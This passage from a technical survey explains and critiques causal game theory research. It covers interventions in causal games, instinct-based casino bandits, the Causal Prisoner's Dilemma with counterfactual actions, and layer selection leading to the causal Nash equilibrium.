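Suppose the state takes the university decision away from workers and sends half of them by lottery, regardless of temperament. If the firm knows about the lottery before it sets up its hiring system, it realises that a degree no longer reveals temperament. Half of the applicants with a degree are hard-working, and so are half of those without one. This is above the threshold of 1/3, so the system hires everyone. University costs 1.5 on average and half the workers go, so the worker's average payoff is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25.

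If the firm does not know about the lottery, the system keeps its old rule, and the result depends on which equilibrium the players were in. Suppose that every worker used to get a degree and the system hired only graduates. Workers whom the lottery sends to university now get 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 on average, and the others get nothing because the system rejects them. The average across all workers is 1.75, compared with 4.25 when the firm knows about the lottery. If the players had been in the equilibrium where only some workers get degrees, the average would be 3.75. Across all the equilibria, the average can be anywhere from 1.75 to 4.25.

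Economic policy often involves pre-policy interventions. Hammond and colleagues apply their method to a proposed British ban on charging new and existing insurance customers different prices. They treat the ban as pre-policy because insurers would hear of it before setting their prices.

Seeing, doing and imagining also lead to different expected payoffs in the hiring game's equilibrium where some workers get degrees. A researcher who sees a graduate knows that the graduate is hard-working, and expects a payoff of 4. If the state instead forces a randomly chosen worker to go to university without telling the firm, the expected payoff is 3.5, since the worker may be lazy. A worker without a degree would have had an expected payoff of about 3.33 if they had gone to university, because two out of three such workers are lazy and the cost would have averaged 5/3.

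Hammond and colleagues give 3.5 as the only answer to this last question. That figure is right for the equilibrium with no degrees, if the system would hire graduates, but it does not account for what the lack of a degree reveals in the equilibrium with some degrees.

Counterfactual questions are harder still if the imagined change happens before the players choose their rules. A game may have several equilibria, and knowing which one the players are in is not enough to determine which one they would have been in after the change. Hammond and colleagues recompute all the rules and report every equilibrium of the changed game. They also describe an alternative that keeps as many of the actual rules as possible.

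Players in these models can have limited rationality. For each decision, the researcher specifies which decision rules are acceptable, given the rest of the game. These are usually the best responses, but they can also be all the rules whose expected payoff is within ε of the best, which gives an ε-equilibrium.

### Interventions that only some players see

In Hammond and colleagues' account, either all the players know about an intervention in time to respond or none of them do. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, removed this restriction. They first break interventions down into four basic operations, which they call primitive interventions:

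- changing how an ordinary variable gets its value, for example by sending every worker to university;
- changing a mechanism variable, such as a player's decision rule;
- adding a variable to the game;
- removing one.

They prove that these four are enough to build any causal intervention. The first is only a convenience, because removing a variable and adding a new one in its place has the same effect.

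Mishra and colleagues handle players with different information by applying changes to the game in stages. They apply the first group of changes, find an equilibrium of the resulting game, and fix the decision rules of the players who will see no later changes. They then repeat the process with the next group of changes and the remaining players. If a player believes in a change that has not happened, they can apply the change, let that player choose, and then undo it. The calculation is generally impractical for large games.

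Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs from those above. Alice and Bob get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other −5. Somebody then changes the game so that both go free if both cooperate, but tells only Alice. Bob, unaware of the change, still defects. Alice sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because she now gets 0 either way if Bob cooperates. If she is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the total payoff is equally likely to be −5 or −4, an average of −4.5. The total was −4 before the change, so rewarding cooperation has made the prisoners worse off overall.

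The result depends on assuming that Alice is equally likely to choose either action. Defecting is never worse for her than cooperating, even in the game she believes she is playing, and it gives her a payoff 3 higher than cooperating if Bob defects. A cautious Alice would defect, and the total would stay at −4.

Stackelberg play fits the same scheme. The leader's commitment is an intervention that fixes the leader's decision rule, and the follower sees it before choosing. In an example that Mishra and colleagues borrow from earlier work, one of the leader's two actions is better whatever the follower does, and the leader gets a payoff of 2 in the only equilibrium of simultaneous play. By committing to the worse action, the leader induces the follower to reply differently and gets 3.

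### Instinct as information

These games do not model players' instincts, because a decision node has no rule until the player supplies one, and so the diagram does not determine what the player would do if left alone. They also exclude hidden common causes. In a structural causal game, each hidden variable affects only one observed variable and is independent of the other hidden variables. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues make a similar assumption, known as causal sufficiency.

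The casino paper of 2015 makes a hidden common cause its subject. One can rearrange its payout table to show what following or opposing the instinct is worth in each case:

| Drunk | Blinking | Instinct | Chance of winning if the gambler follows it | Chance of winning if the gambler opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Machine 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| No | Yes | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Yes | No | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
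| Yes | Yes | Machine 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average | | | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Random assignment gives 0.30 in every row, halfway between following the instinct and opposing it. No strategy can do better than the 0.45 from opposing it. Even a gambler who could see both hidden facts would choose the same machines, because the machine the instinct rejects is the better one in every row.

A real gambler does not have the table and has to learn by playing. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem. Bareinboim and colleagues tried four standard bandit algorithms in a simulation of the casino. After many plays, all four chose the right machine no more often than chance. This is because they estimated each machine's average payout when the algorithm picks it, which is 0.30 for both machines.

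Bareinboim and colleagues propose a different quantity to maximise. If X′ is the gambler's instinct and Yₓ is the result of playing machine x, a gambler with the instinct x′ should choose the machine x for which

E[Yₓ | X′ = x′]

is largest. This is the average result of playing x among people who were about to play x′. They call the rule the regret decision criterion, since it asks whether the player would regret following the instinct. It doesn't always recommend the opposite of the instinct. If people's instincts were good, it would recommend following them.

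### Measuring what an instinct is worth

To estimate these averages, Bareinboim and colleagues use the procedure described earlier, in which a researcher stops players just before they act, records their instincts and assigns their actions at random. In later papers, it is called counterfactual randomisation. After many repetitions, the researcher averages the rewards for each combination of instinct and action.

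The casino's 4,000 gamblers would split into four groups of about 1,000. About 150 people would win in each of the two groups where the random choice matched the gambler's instinct, and about 450 in each of the other two. An ordinary randomised trial does not record the instinct, so it combines the two groups at each machine. The result is about 600 winners among 2,000 people, or 30%, at both machines, which hides the difference between the groups.

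Because people often change their minds, Maiti and colleagues define a player's instinct as the final choice that the player has decided to carry out. It doesn't matter how the player arrived at that choice, so an instinct may be the result of long thought. For example, a gambler who first walks towards machine 0, notices the lights and then reaches for the lever of machine 1 has an instinct for machine 1.

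The procedure also relies on the interruption not changing the gambler's instinct. Gamblers who expect to be stopped may form their intentions differently, and those who have learned to do the opposite may start to second-guess their first choice. If so, the instinct may no longer depend on drink and lights in the same way, and the 0.45 would then no longer apply.

With only two actions, one can avoid interrupting anybody. Half of all gamblers have an instinct for machine 0, and when they follow it they win 15% of the time. Let z be the win rate on machine 0 of the other half, who have an instinct for machine 1. Random assignment mixes the two halves equally and gives 30%, so

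0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × z,

and z = 0.45. A researcher could work this out from the inspectors' figures and from watching ordinary customers. With three machines, the corresponding equation has two unknowns, and interruption or further knowledge of the causes becomes necessary.

Bareinboim and colleagues tested the idea with Thompson sampling, one of the four standard algorithms. It keeps a range of plausible payout rates for each machine, draws a value at random from each range, and plays the machine with the highest draw. They compared three versions over 1,000 simulated rounds of 1,000 plays each. The ordinary version did not use the instinct, and the second kept separate estimates for each instinct. The causal version did the same but started with the payouts of people who follow their instincts, so it only had to estimate the payouts from opposing them. It also gave extra weight to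 whichever action looked better so far.

Regret measures how far each version fell short of a player who always knows the best machine. It averaged about 150 per round for the ordinary version, 11 for the version with separate estimates and 1 for the causal version. So over 90% of the improvement came from treating the instinct as one more piece of information, which an ordinary learning algorithm can do once the instinct is recorded. The causal analysis gave the reason to record it and also gave the algorithm a faster start.

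They also simulated a second casino in which observation and experiment favour different machines:

| Drunk | Blinking | Instinct | Chance of winning on machine 0 | Chance of winning on machine 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Machine 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| No | Yes | Machine 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | Machine 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | Machine 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Customers who choose machine 0 win 40% of the time and those who choose machine 1 win 15%, so machine 0 looks much better to an onlooker. Under random assignment, machine 1 is slightly better, at 37.5% against 35%. People whose instinct is to choose machine 0 do best on machine 1, where they win 60% of the time, and people whose instinct is to choose machine 1 do best on machine 0, where they win 30%. Playing against instinct again wins 45% of the time on average. The three versions of the algorithm ranked in the same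 order as before, with regrets of about 84, 13 and 5.

### When an instinct is worth nothing

An instinct can help only if it carries information about the reward. It carries none if no hidden factor influences both, which one can prove in a few lines.

Let U₁ stand for the hidden variables that determine the instinct, so that X′ = f(U₁). Let U₂ stand for the hidden variables that affect the reward, so that the reward from action x is Yₓ = g(x, U₂). If there is no hidden common cause, U₁ and U₂ have no variables in common and are independent of each other. The expected reward from action x, for a player whose instinct is x′, is

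E[Yₓ | X′ = x′] = Σ g(x, u) P(U₂ = u | X′ = x′),

where the sum runs over the possible values u of U₂. The instinct depends only on U₁, and U₁ is independent of U₂, so learning the instinct does not change the probabilities of U₂. One can therefore replace P(U₂ = u | X′ = x′) with P(U₂ = u), which gives

E[Yₓ | X′ = x′] = Σ g(x, u) P(U₂ = u) = E[Yₓ].

Now let the player follow any rule h that turns an instinct x′ into an action h(x′), and write r(x) for E[Yₓ]. The expected reward is

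Σ P(X′ = x′) r(h(x′)),

where the sum runs over the possible instincts. This is a weighted average of the rewards from fixed actions, so it cannot be larger than the best of them. A player without a hidden common cause can ignore the instinct and simply take the action with the highest r(x). Following the instinct is one of the rules that the proof covers, so it cannot beat the best fixed action either. If the player can observe something that influences both the instinct and the reward, such as the weather, the same argument applies separately to each kind of weather.

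Bareinboim and colleagues point out that when x and x′ are the same action, the result means that people who choose the action get the same average reward as people assigned to it at random. A difference between these averages is therefore evidence of a hidden common cause.

A hidden common cause is necessary but not sufficient for an instinct to be useful. Suppose that the gamblers in the first casino ignored the lights, so that sober people always had an instinct for machine 0 and drunk people for machine 1. Drink would still influence both the instinct and the odds. But a sober gambler wins on machine 0 with probability 0.10 or 0.50, depending on the lights, and on machine 1 with probability 0.50 or 0.10. A drunk gambler's chances are 0.40 or 0.20 on one machine and 0.20 or 0.40 on the other. Each machine therefore averages 0.30 for both kinds of gambler, so without knowledge of the lights,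 every rule wins 30% of the time and the instinct does not help.

For a single decision-maker facing fixed odds, taking the instinct into account can never do harm, because the player can still choose a rule that ignores it. But a casino can change its odds. If the owners noticed that gamblers had all begun to oppose their instincts, they could swap the two machines' chances of winning in every row of the table. Inspectors who assigned people to machines at random would still find a payout of 30%, but gamblers who opposed their instincts would again win only 15% of the time.

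## 2025: causal normal form games

In a game, the payoff from an action depends on what the other players do, and they may have instincts too. Maiti and colleagues extended the casino analysis to games in a technical report from Columbia's Causal Artificial Intelligence Lab, first issued in January 2025 and revised by July. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists a 2026 paper with almost the same abstract, *A Causal Approach to Game Theory*.

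### Three kinds of action

The model starts from a causal multi-agent system, which consists of:

- a structural causal model;
- a set of players;
- action variables, each of which belongs to one player only;
- reward variables for each player, which record what the player receives.

The equation for an action variable produces the player's instinct, X′. The hidden variables in this equation may also appear in the equations for the rewards, including the other players' rewards, so the model allows hidden common causes. A causal normal form game adds to this system a list of the kinds of action each player may use and a function that turns each player's rewards into a numerical payoff.

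A natural action (L1) leaves the equation unchanged. Each player has exactly one and can carry it out without knowing anything about the causal model. An interventional action (L2) replaces the equation with a constant. A player with k possible actions has k interventional actions and may randomise over them.

For a counterfactual action (L3), the player notes the instinct and then applies a rule h to it:

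X′ = f(U), X = h(X′),

where U stands for the hidden variables that produce the instinct. If the player can only cooperate or defect, there are four such rules:

| Rule | Action if the instinct is to cooperate | Action if the instinct is to defect | Same as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Cooperate | Defect | The natural action |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | do(X = cooperate) |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | do(X = defect) |
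| Oppose | Defect | Cooperate | Neither L1 nor L2 |

A player who may use L3 actions can therefore do everything that L1 and L2 allow. With two actions, the only addition is to oppose the instinct. In general, a rule assigns one of k actions to each of k instincts, so there are kᵏ rules, or 4 for k = 2, 27 for k = 3 and 3,125 for k = 5. Of the 3,125, five ignore the instinct, one follows it, and the other 3,119 have no counterpart in L1 or L2. A full payoff table for two such players would have almost 9.8 million cells, compared with 25 in the classical game.

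A player who knows the other's strategy can find a best response by using the regret decision criterion from the casino example to pick the best action separately for each instinct. With five actions, this requires computing 25 averages rather than 3,125.

### The Causal Prisoner's Dilemma

The main example adds hidden circumstances to the Prisoner's Dilemma, such as the temperament of the police, the competence of the defence lawyer and the disposition of the judge. Each prisoner's circumstances are either good (U = 1) or bad (U = 0), and they are bad with probability 0.6, independently of the other prisoner's. The prisoners cannot observe these circumstances, but may respond to them without knowing it.

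How a prisoner responds depends on a second hidden variable, R, which is 1 if the prisoner reads the circumstances correctly and 0 otherwise. With cooperation written as 0 and defection as 1, the instinct is

X′ = R ⊕ U.

The symbol ⊕ is the exclusive-or, which equals 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. A prisoner who reads the circumstances correctly thus has an instinct to cooperate when they are good and to defect when they are bad, while a prisoner who reads them wrongly has the opposite instincts. Both prisoners always read their circumstances correctly in world M1 and wrongly in world M2.

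The payoffs depend on both prisoners' actions and both prisoners' circumstances, with player 1 first throughout:

| Circumstances | Probability | Both cooperate | 1 cooperates, 2 defects | 1 defects, 2 cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad | 0.36 | −1.4, −1.4 | −14, 0 | 0, −14 | 0, 0 |
| Bad, good | 0.24 | −1, −1 | −8, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −8 |
| Good, bad | 0.24 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, −8 | −8, 0 |
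| Good, good | 0.16 | 0, 0 | 0, −3 | −3, 0 | 0, 0 |

If both prisoners ignore their instincts, each classical payoff is the average of a column, weighted by the row probabilities. If both defect, player 1 gets −8 in the third row and 0 in the others, which averages 0.24 × (−8) = −1.92. If both cooperate, each averages −0.98. If only one defects, the defector averages −0.48 and the cooperator −6.96. Rounded, these are the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma table at the beginning. The calculation doesn't use the variable R, so M1 and M2 have the same classical table and the same Nash equilibrium, in which each prisoner gets about −1.9.

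Now suppose that both prisoners follow their instincts. In M1, both defect in the first row, only player 1 defects in the second, only player 2 defects in the third, and both cooperate in the fourth. Each of these cells contains 0, 0, so neither prisoner is ever punished. In M2, they do the opposite. Both cooperate when both have bad circumstances, and a prisoner with bad circumstances cooperates while one with good circumstances defects. Player 1's average is then

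0.36 × (−1.4) + 0.24 × (−8) = −2.42,

and player 2's is the same. Following instinct is therefore better than the classical equilibrium in M1 and worse in M2.

An experimenter who compared only the average payoffs of randomly assigned actions could not tell the two worlds apart, but an onlooker who watched prisoners act on impulse easily could, because nobody is punished in M1. In *Sequential Causal Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026), the same two prisoners meet repeatedly.

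### From instinct to opposing it

If both prisoners may use counterfactual actions, each has four options. Here are the average payoffs in M2, calculated from the outcomes above:

| | Player 2 follows instinct | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 opposes instinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 follows instinct** | −2.42, −2.42 | −1.22, −2.66 | −8.88, 0 | −7.68, −0.24 |
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −2.66, −1.22 | −0.98, −0.98 | −6.96, −0.48 | −5.28, −0.24 |
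| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −8.88 | −0.48, −6.96 | −1.92, −1.92 | −2.40, 0 |
| **Player 1 opposes instinct** | −0.24, −7.68 | −0.24, −5.28 | 0, −2.40 | 0, 0 |

The four cells in the middle are the classical Prisoner's Dilemma. In one of the other cells, player 1 defects and player 2 opposes instinct. Player 2's instincts in M2 are wrong, so opposing them means defecting in bad circumstances and cooperating in good ones. Player 1 then gets −8 in the third row of the outcome table, −3 in the fourth and 0 in the others, an average of −2.40. Player 2 gets 0 in every row.

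Maiti and colleagues describe four changes of strategy that lead from instinct to the bottom right corner:

| Change | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Follows instinct | Follows instinct | −2.42, −2.42 |
| (a) Player 1 ignores instinct | Defects | Follows instinct | 0, −8.88 |
| (b) Player 2 ignores instinct | Defects | Defects | −1.92, −1.92 |
| (c) Player 2 uses instinct as a clue | Defects | Opposes instinct | −2.40, 0 |
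| (d) Player 1 does the same | Opposes instinct | Opposes instinct | 0, 0 |

Every change benefits the player who makes it. Changes (a), (b) and (c) also harm the other player, but (d) does not, because player 2 already has a payoff of 0. Classical analysis stops after (b), where neither player can gain by switching to another fixed action.

The final outcome is a Nash equilibrium. If player 2 opposes instinct, player 1 gets 0 by doing the same, −2.40 by defecting, −5.28 by cooperating and −7.68 by following instinct. The table is symmetric, so player 2 cannot gain by changing strategy either.

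It is also the only equilibrium. In every column, opposing instinct gives player 1 more than following it or cooperating, so a player who wants the best payoff will never follow instinct or cooperate. Once both players have ruled out those two options, opposing instinct gives a player 0 whether the other defects or opposes, while defecting gives −1.92 if the other defects and −2.40 if the other opposes.

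If player 2 follows instinct, though, player 1 does worse by opposing instinct (−0.24) than by defecting (0). Opposing instinct therefore doesn't dominate defecting in the usual sense, which requires a strategy to do at least as well whatever the other players do. The example thus conflicts with the abstract of *A Causal Approach to Game Theory*, which describes counterfactually rational strategies as dominating those of standard game theory, if "dominating" has its usual meaning there.

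Maiti and colleagues present the four changes as illustrating how human rationality develops, from raw intuition through game theory to the strategic use of intuition. Given the payoffs, the middle stage is unnecessary. After change (a), player 2's best reply is to oppose instinct, which yields 0, whereas defecting yields −1.92. Player 2 makes change (b) only because player 2 has not yet considered using the instinct.

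Maiti and colleagues ran a simulation using independent Q-learning, in which each player learns the value of its actions by trial and error, without a model of the other player. Every 20,000 steps, they gave one of the players access to the next kind of action, and the payoffs changed much as in the table. This confirms that simple learning programs can find the best replies, but not that they would start to use their instincts unprompted, because the experimenters decided when each new kind of action became available.

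As in the casino, flipping a coin gives a payoff halfway between those of following instinct and opposing it. If player 2 cooperates, for instance, a coin flip gives player 1 −0.73, following instinct gives 0.49 less, and opposing it gives 0.49 more. A player who knows that their instinct is bad can therefore gain as much by opposing it as they would by following a good one.

The instincts in M1 are the reverse of those in M2, so the table for M1 is the same as for M2 with the labels "follows instinct" and "opposes instinct" swapped. The only equilibrium in M1 is for both prisoners to follow their instincts, which again yields 0 each. In both worlds, the prisoners end up defecting in bad circumstances and cooperating in good ones, but they do this by following their instincts in M1 and by opposing them in M2.

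### What a classical payoff table leaves open

According to a theorem in the 2025 report, M1 and M2 are an instance of something general. For every normal-form game, there are two causal games with the same classical payoff table whose natural payoffs lie on either side of the Nash equilibrium payoff:

µ₂ ≤ µ_NE ≤ µ₁.

Here µ₁ and µ₂ are what players get in the two causal games by following their instincts, and µ_NE is what they get in the Nash equilibrium.

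The January version of the proof builds the two games by adding a bonus to the original payoffs. Each player has an instinct drawn at random, with each of the player's k actions equally likely. If the player's action matches the instinct, the bonus is M(k − 1), where M is a large number. If not, the bonus is −M.

An action chosen without regard to the instinct matches it with probability 1/k. The average bonus is therefore

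(1/k) × M(k − 1) − ((k − 1)/k) × M = 0,

and the classical table stays as it was. A player who follows the instinct always gets M(k − 1), which can be as large as one likes. Reversing the signs produces the other game, in which following instinct is as harmful as one likes. The January proof does this for a single player, but the same bonus works for every player who has at least two actions.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with M = 10, both prisoners' instincts are fair coin flips, so following them leads to each of the four classical cells equally often, for an average classical payoff of −2.6 each. With the bonus, following instinct yields 7.4, and with the signs reversed it yields −12.6. The classical equilibrium yields −1.9 in both cases. *Learning in Causal Markov Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) proves a similar theorem for games with many moves and notes that the gap can be arbitrarily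 large.

The July version of the proof is flawed because it draws each player's instinct from the Nash equilibrium strategy instead of making all actions equally likely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the instinct is then always to defect, so defectors always get the bonus and cooperators always get the penalty. This changes the classical table that the construction was supposed to preserve. The July proof works only if the equilibrium strategy gives every action the same probability. The January construction does not have this problem, so the theorem about natural payoffs still holds.

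In July, Maiti and colleagues also stated the result for equilibrium payoffs in games where players may use both natural and interventional actions. The upper half of this stronger claim is correct, because a large enough bonus for following instinct will lead a player to follow it. The lower half does not follow from the proof, because a player can ignore a harmful instinct. In M2, a player who can follow instinct, cooperate or defect always does best by defecting, so each player's equilibrium payoff stays at −1.92. In a one-player game, the lower half is impossible, because an extra option can't reduce the best available payoff.

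The theorem proves that such causal games exist, but not that they are common. Its construction gives players an enormous reward for doing what they were about to do anyway, and it is hard to think of a real interaction that works like this. Measuring how often instincts carry useful information would require data on what people were inclined to do and what they would have received from each action. Maiti and colleagues ran only simulations, using causal models they wrote themselves.

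Maiti and colleagues also conclude that causal normal form games are strictly more expressive than normal-form games. This is right in the sense that two different causal games can share one classical table. But the four-by-four table above also defines a normal-form game, and they acknowledge that one can treat it that way once its payoffs are calculated. The causal model is needed to calculate the extra payoffs, and it also shows how a player can carry out the extra actions. The theorem therefore limits what one can infer from the classical table without limiting what a larger payoff table can represent.

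### The paradox of rationality

Game theorists have long known of games in which irrational players end up better off than rational ones, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Traveler's Dilemma. Maiti and colleagues call this the paradox of rationality and claim to resolve it. On their account, whether a player should follow instinct or reason strategically depends on the causal model, and the classical table does not contain enough information to decide.

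This explains how acting on impulse can be better than playing the classical equilibrium. But the prisoners in M1 are irrational only in that they cannot give reasons for what they do. They do well because their instincts respond correctly to circumstances that affect their prison sentences. A prisoner who knew this would follow instinct deliberately, as a best response, and it is not paradoxical for a player to do better with more information.

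The example is also unusually favourable to instinct. In every row of the outcome table, both prisoners get 0, the highest payoff in the table, if each defects in bad circumstances and cooperates in good ones. If both prisoners knew all the circumstances, they would have no conflict of interest. When both have bad circumstances, for example, defecting gives a prisoner 0 whatever the other does, and mutual defection is best for both. The dilemma arises only when one averages the payoffs over the rows, as prisoners must if they ignore their circumstances.

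A small change to the example brings the dilemma back. Suppose that in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, good circumstances add 0.9 to a prisoner's payoff and bad ones subtract 0.6, whatever the prisoners do. These effects average to zero, so the classical table is unchanged. Circumstances still influence both instinct and payoff, and a prisoner can still infer them from instinct. But defecting now beats cooperating by the same margin in good and bad circumstances, so this knowledge doesn't help. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even if both prisoners may use any counterfactual action.

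The original paradox does not depend on hidden circumstances. Maiti and colleagues give an example in which mutual defection is worth −2 to each prisoner and mutual cooperation −1. If loyalty gives each prisoner a 90% chance of cooperating, independently of the other, they get −1.46 each on average. If the chance is 50%, they get −2.5. At 90%, the loyal prisoners do better than two rational ones, but each would do better still by defecting. The causal model describes this conflict between what is good for each prisoner and what is good for both, but does not remove it.

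The Traveler's Dilemma is similar, since the airline's payments depend only on the two claims. Unless a hidden factor links the travellers' instincts to the payments or to each other, counterfactual actions cannot improve on fixed ones, and the only equilibrium is still for both to claim $2. The model therefore does not explain why most people in Goeree and Holt's experiment made high claims when the penalty was small.

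Even in the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma, the good outcome requires fairly accurate instincts. M1 and M2 are the extreme cases, in which the prisoners are always right or always wrong. Suppose instead that each reads the circumstances correctly with probability r, that their errors are independent of each other and of the circumstances, and that neither can tell when a reading is wrong. The corners of the M2 table then give the payoff from following instinct, since opposing instinct in M2 amounts to acting on a correct reading and following it amounts to acting on a wrong one. If both follow their instincts, each gets on average

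r² × 0 + r(1 − r) × (−0.24 − 7.68) + (1 − r)² × (−2.42).

One can calculate the other payoffs in the same way. For player 1, they are:

| Chance of a correct reading | Both follow instinct | 1 defects, 2 follows instinct | 1 follows instinct, 2 defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | −2.40 | 0 | −1.92 |
| 90% | −0.74 | −2.16 | −0.89 | −1.92 |
| 75% | −1.64 | −1.80 | −2.22 | −1.92 |
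| 70% | −1.88 | −1.68 | −2.66 | −1.92 |
| 50% | −2.59 | −1.20 | −4.44 | −1.92 |

It is an equilibrium for both prisoners to follow their instincts if each is right at least about 73% of the time. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium up to about 78%, so the prisoners may still both defect. Below about 69%, both would be better off defecting than following their instincts.

Between 69% and 73%, the prisoners face a new Prisoner's Dilemma, in which following instinct takes the place of cooperating. At 70%, each gets −1.88 if both follow instinct and −1.92 if both defect. But each does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting −1.68 instead of −1.88 if the other follows instinct, and −1.92 instead of −2.66 if the other defects.

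## 2025: choosing how to reason, and the causal Nash equilibrium

In the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma, prisoners whose instincts are always right or always wrong do better when both may use counterfactual actions than when both must ignore their instincts. But Maiti and colleagues give a second example in which a player ends up worse off because a counterfactual action is available. To address this, they let players decide in advance which kinds of action to allow themselves.

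### An extra option that does harm

Two players each choose 0 or 1. Their instincts are independent, and each instinct is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The payoffs depend only on whether each player acts with instinct or against it, with player 1 first throughout:

| | Player 2 acts with instinct | Player 2 acts against instinct |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 acts with instinct** | −2, 2 | −2, −6 |
| **Player 1 acts against instinct** | 2, −2 | −4, 0 |

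A player who takes a fixed action, always 0 or always 1, acts with instinct half of the time. If both players take fixed actions, all four cells are equally likely and each player gets −1.5 on average. One can work out the other averages in the same way. In this example player 2 may follow instinct or take a fixed action, but may not oppose instinct:

| | Player 2 follows instinct | Player 2 takes a fixed action |
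|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 follows instinct** | −2, 2 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 takes a fixed action** | 0, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Player 1 opposes instinct** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Suppose first that player 1 is not allowed to oppose instinct either, so the bottom row is missing. In both remaining rows, player 2 does better by following instinct. Player 1 can foresee this and takes a fixed action, getting 0 instead of −2. Player 2 also gets 0.

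Now give player 1 the bottom row. Opposing instinct is better for player 1 than either alternative, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can foresee this too. Following instinct would now yield −2, so player 2 takes a fixed action and gets −1. Player 1 also gets −1, which is 1 less than before. (Maiti and colleagues write −1.5 for this equilibrium in one sentence, but their own table gives −1. The figure of −1.5 belongs to the game in which both players may only take fixed actions.)

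An extra option cannot hurt a player if the other players' behaviour stays fixed, just as it cannot hurt a gambler facing fixed odds. In *Sequential Causal Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim prove that the best counterfactual reply to any given strategies of the other players is at least as good as the best interventional one. In the example, too, opposing instinct gives player 1 the highest payoff in both columns. Player 1 ends up worse off because the new option leads player 2 to switch from the left column to the right one.

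If player 2 may oppose instinct as well, player 1 does even worse. No combination of pure strategies is then stable. If player 1 opposes instinct, player 2 prefers to oppose it too. Player 1 would then rather follow instinct, which makes player 2 prefer to follow it as well, and player 1 then wants to oppose it again. In equilibrium, player 1 acts against instinct 80% of the time and player 2 does so two thirds of the time. On average, player 1 gets −2 and player 2 gets −1.2. A Nash equilibrium in which every player may use any counterfactual policy can be called a counterfactual-policy equilibrium.

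### Choosing layers before actions

Maiti and colleagues label natural, interventional and counterfactual actions L1, L2 and L3, after the layers of the Pearl Causal Hierarchy (PCH). They define a restricted version of a causal game, called a PCH projection, that keeps the causal model and the payoffs but limits each player to one of four sets of actions: L1, L2, L1 and L2 together, or L3.

The layer selection game comes before the actual game. Each player picks one of the four sets, and the payoffs are those of a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game that results. For the second example, in which player 2 has no L3 actions, the layer selection game looks like this:

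| | Player 2 picks L1 | Player 2 picks L2 | Player 2 picks L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks L1** | −2, 2 | −2, −2 | −2, 2 |
| **Player 1 picks L2** | 0, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks L1 and L2** | 0, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks L3** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

Each cell is the solution of a smaller game. For example, the −1, −1 in the bottom right is the outcome found above for a player 1 who may oppose instinct.

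A procedure called Find-CNE turns such a table into a prediction:

1. Solve every restricted game and enter its equilibrium payoffs in the layer table.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the layer selection game.
3. For each player, combine all the sets that the player picks with positive probability.
4. Find a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game in which the players have these combined sets.

The strategies from step 4 form a causal Nash equilibrium. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues used the same name for a different concept. In *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim use it for a counterfactual-policy equilibrium, with no prior choice of layers.

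In the second example, step 2 can lead to player 1 picking L2 and player 2 picking L1 and L2. Both players then get 0, and neither can gain by switching. Player 1 would get −2 from L1, 0 from L1 and L2, or −1 from L3, while player 2 would get 0 from L1 or −1.5 from L2. In step 4, player 2 follows instinct and player 1 takes a fixed action, so both get 0. Maiti and colleagues describe player 1 as "forgetting" L3, and player 1 is better off by 1 as a result.

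In the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma, neither prisoner has a reason to forget anything. The layer table below is for prisoners whose instincts are always wrong. Having L1 as well as L2 makes no difference to them, so the table uses one row and one column for both {L2} and {L1, L2}.

| | Player 2 picks L1 | Player 2 picks L2, with or without L1 | Player 2 picks L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks L1** | −2.42, −2.42 | −8.88, 0 | −8.88, 0 |
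| **Player 1 picks L2, with or without L1** | 0, −8.88 | −1.92, −1.92 | −2.40, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks L3** | 0, −8.88 | 0, −2.40 | 0, 0 |

L1 is never a prisoner's best choice. L3 is strictly the best choice against a prisoner who picks anything other than L1, so both pick L3. In step 4, both act against their instincts and each gets 0. If the prisoners' instincts are always right, each gets 0 under any pair of sets that lets both follow instinct, so they don't need L3.

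### Existence and dominance

Maiti and colleagues apply Nash's theorem twice to prove that every causal normal form game has a causal Nash equilibrium. Each player chooses from at most four sets, so the layer selection game is finite and has an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. The restricted game in step 4 is also finite, because each player has finitely many actions and therefore finitely many rules from instinct to action.

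The dominance theorem also requires the equilibrium of the layer selection game to be pure, meaning that every player picks one set with certainty. Under this condition, no player can get a higher equilibrium payoff by switching to a different set while the others keep theirs. This nearly restates the definition of an equilibrium, because if such a switch were profitable, the original choice of layers would not have been one.

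The theorem compares the sets open to one player, with the other players' sets held fixed. It does not compare a causal Nash equilibrium with the classical one, and both players can be worse off in the causal one. Suppose that instincts are again independent coin flips. Whenever a player acts against instinct, that player gains 1 and the other loses 3. The payoffs are then:

| | Player 2 takes a fixed action | Player 2 opposes instinct |
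|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 takes a fixed action** | −1, −1 | −2.5, −0.5 |
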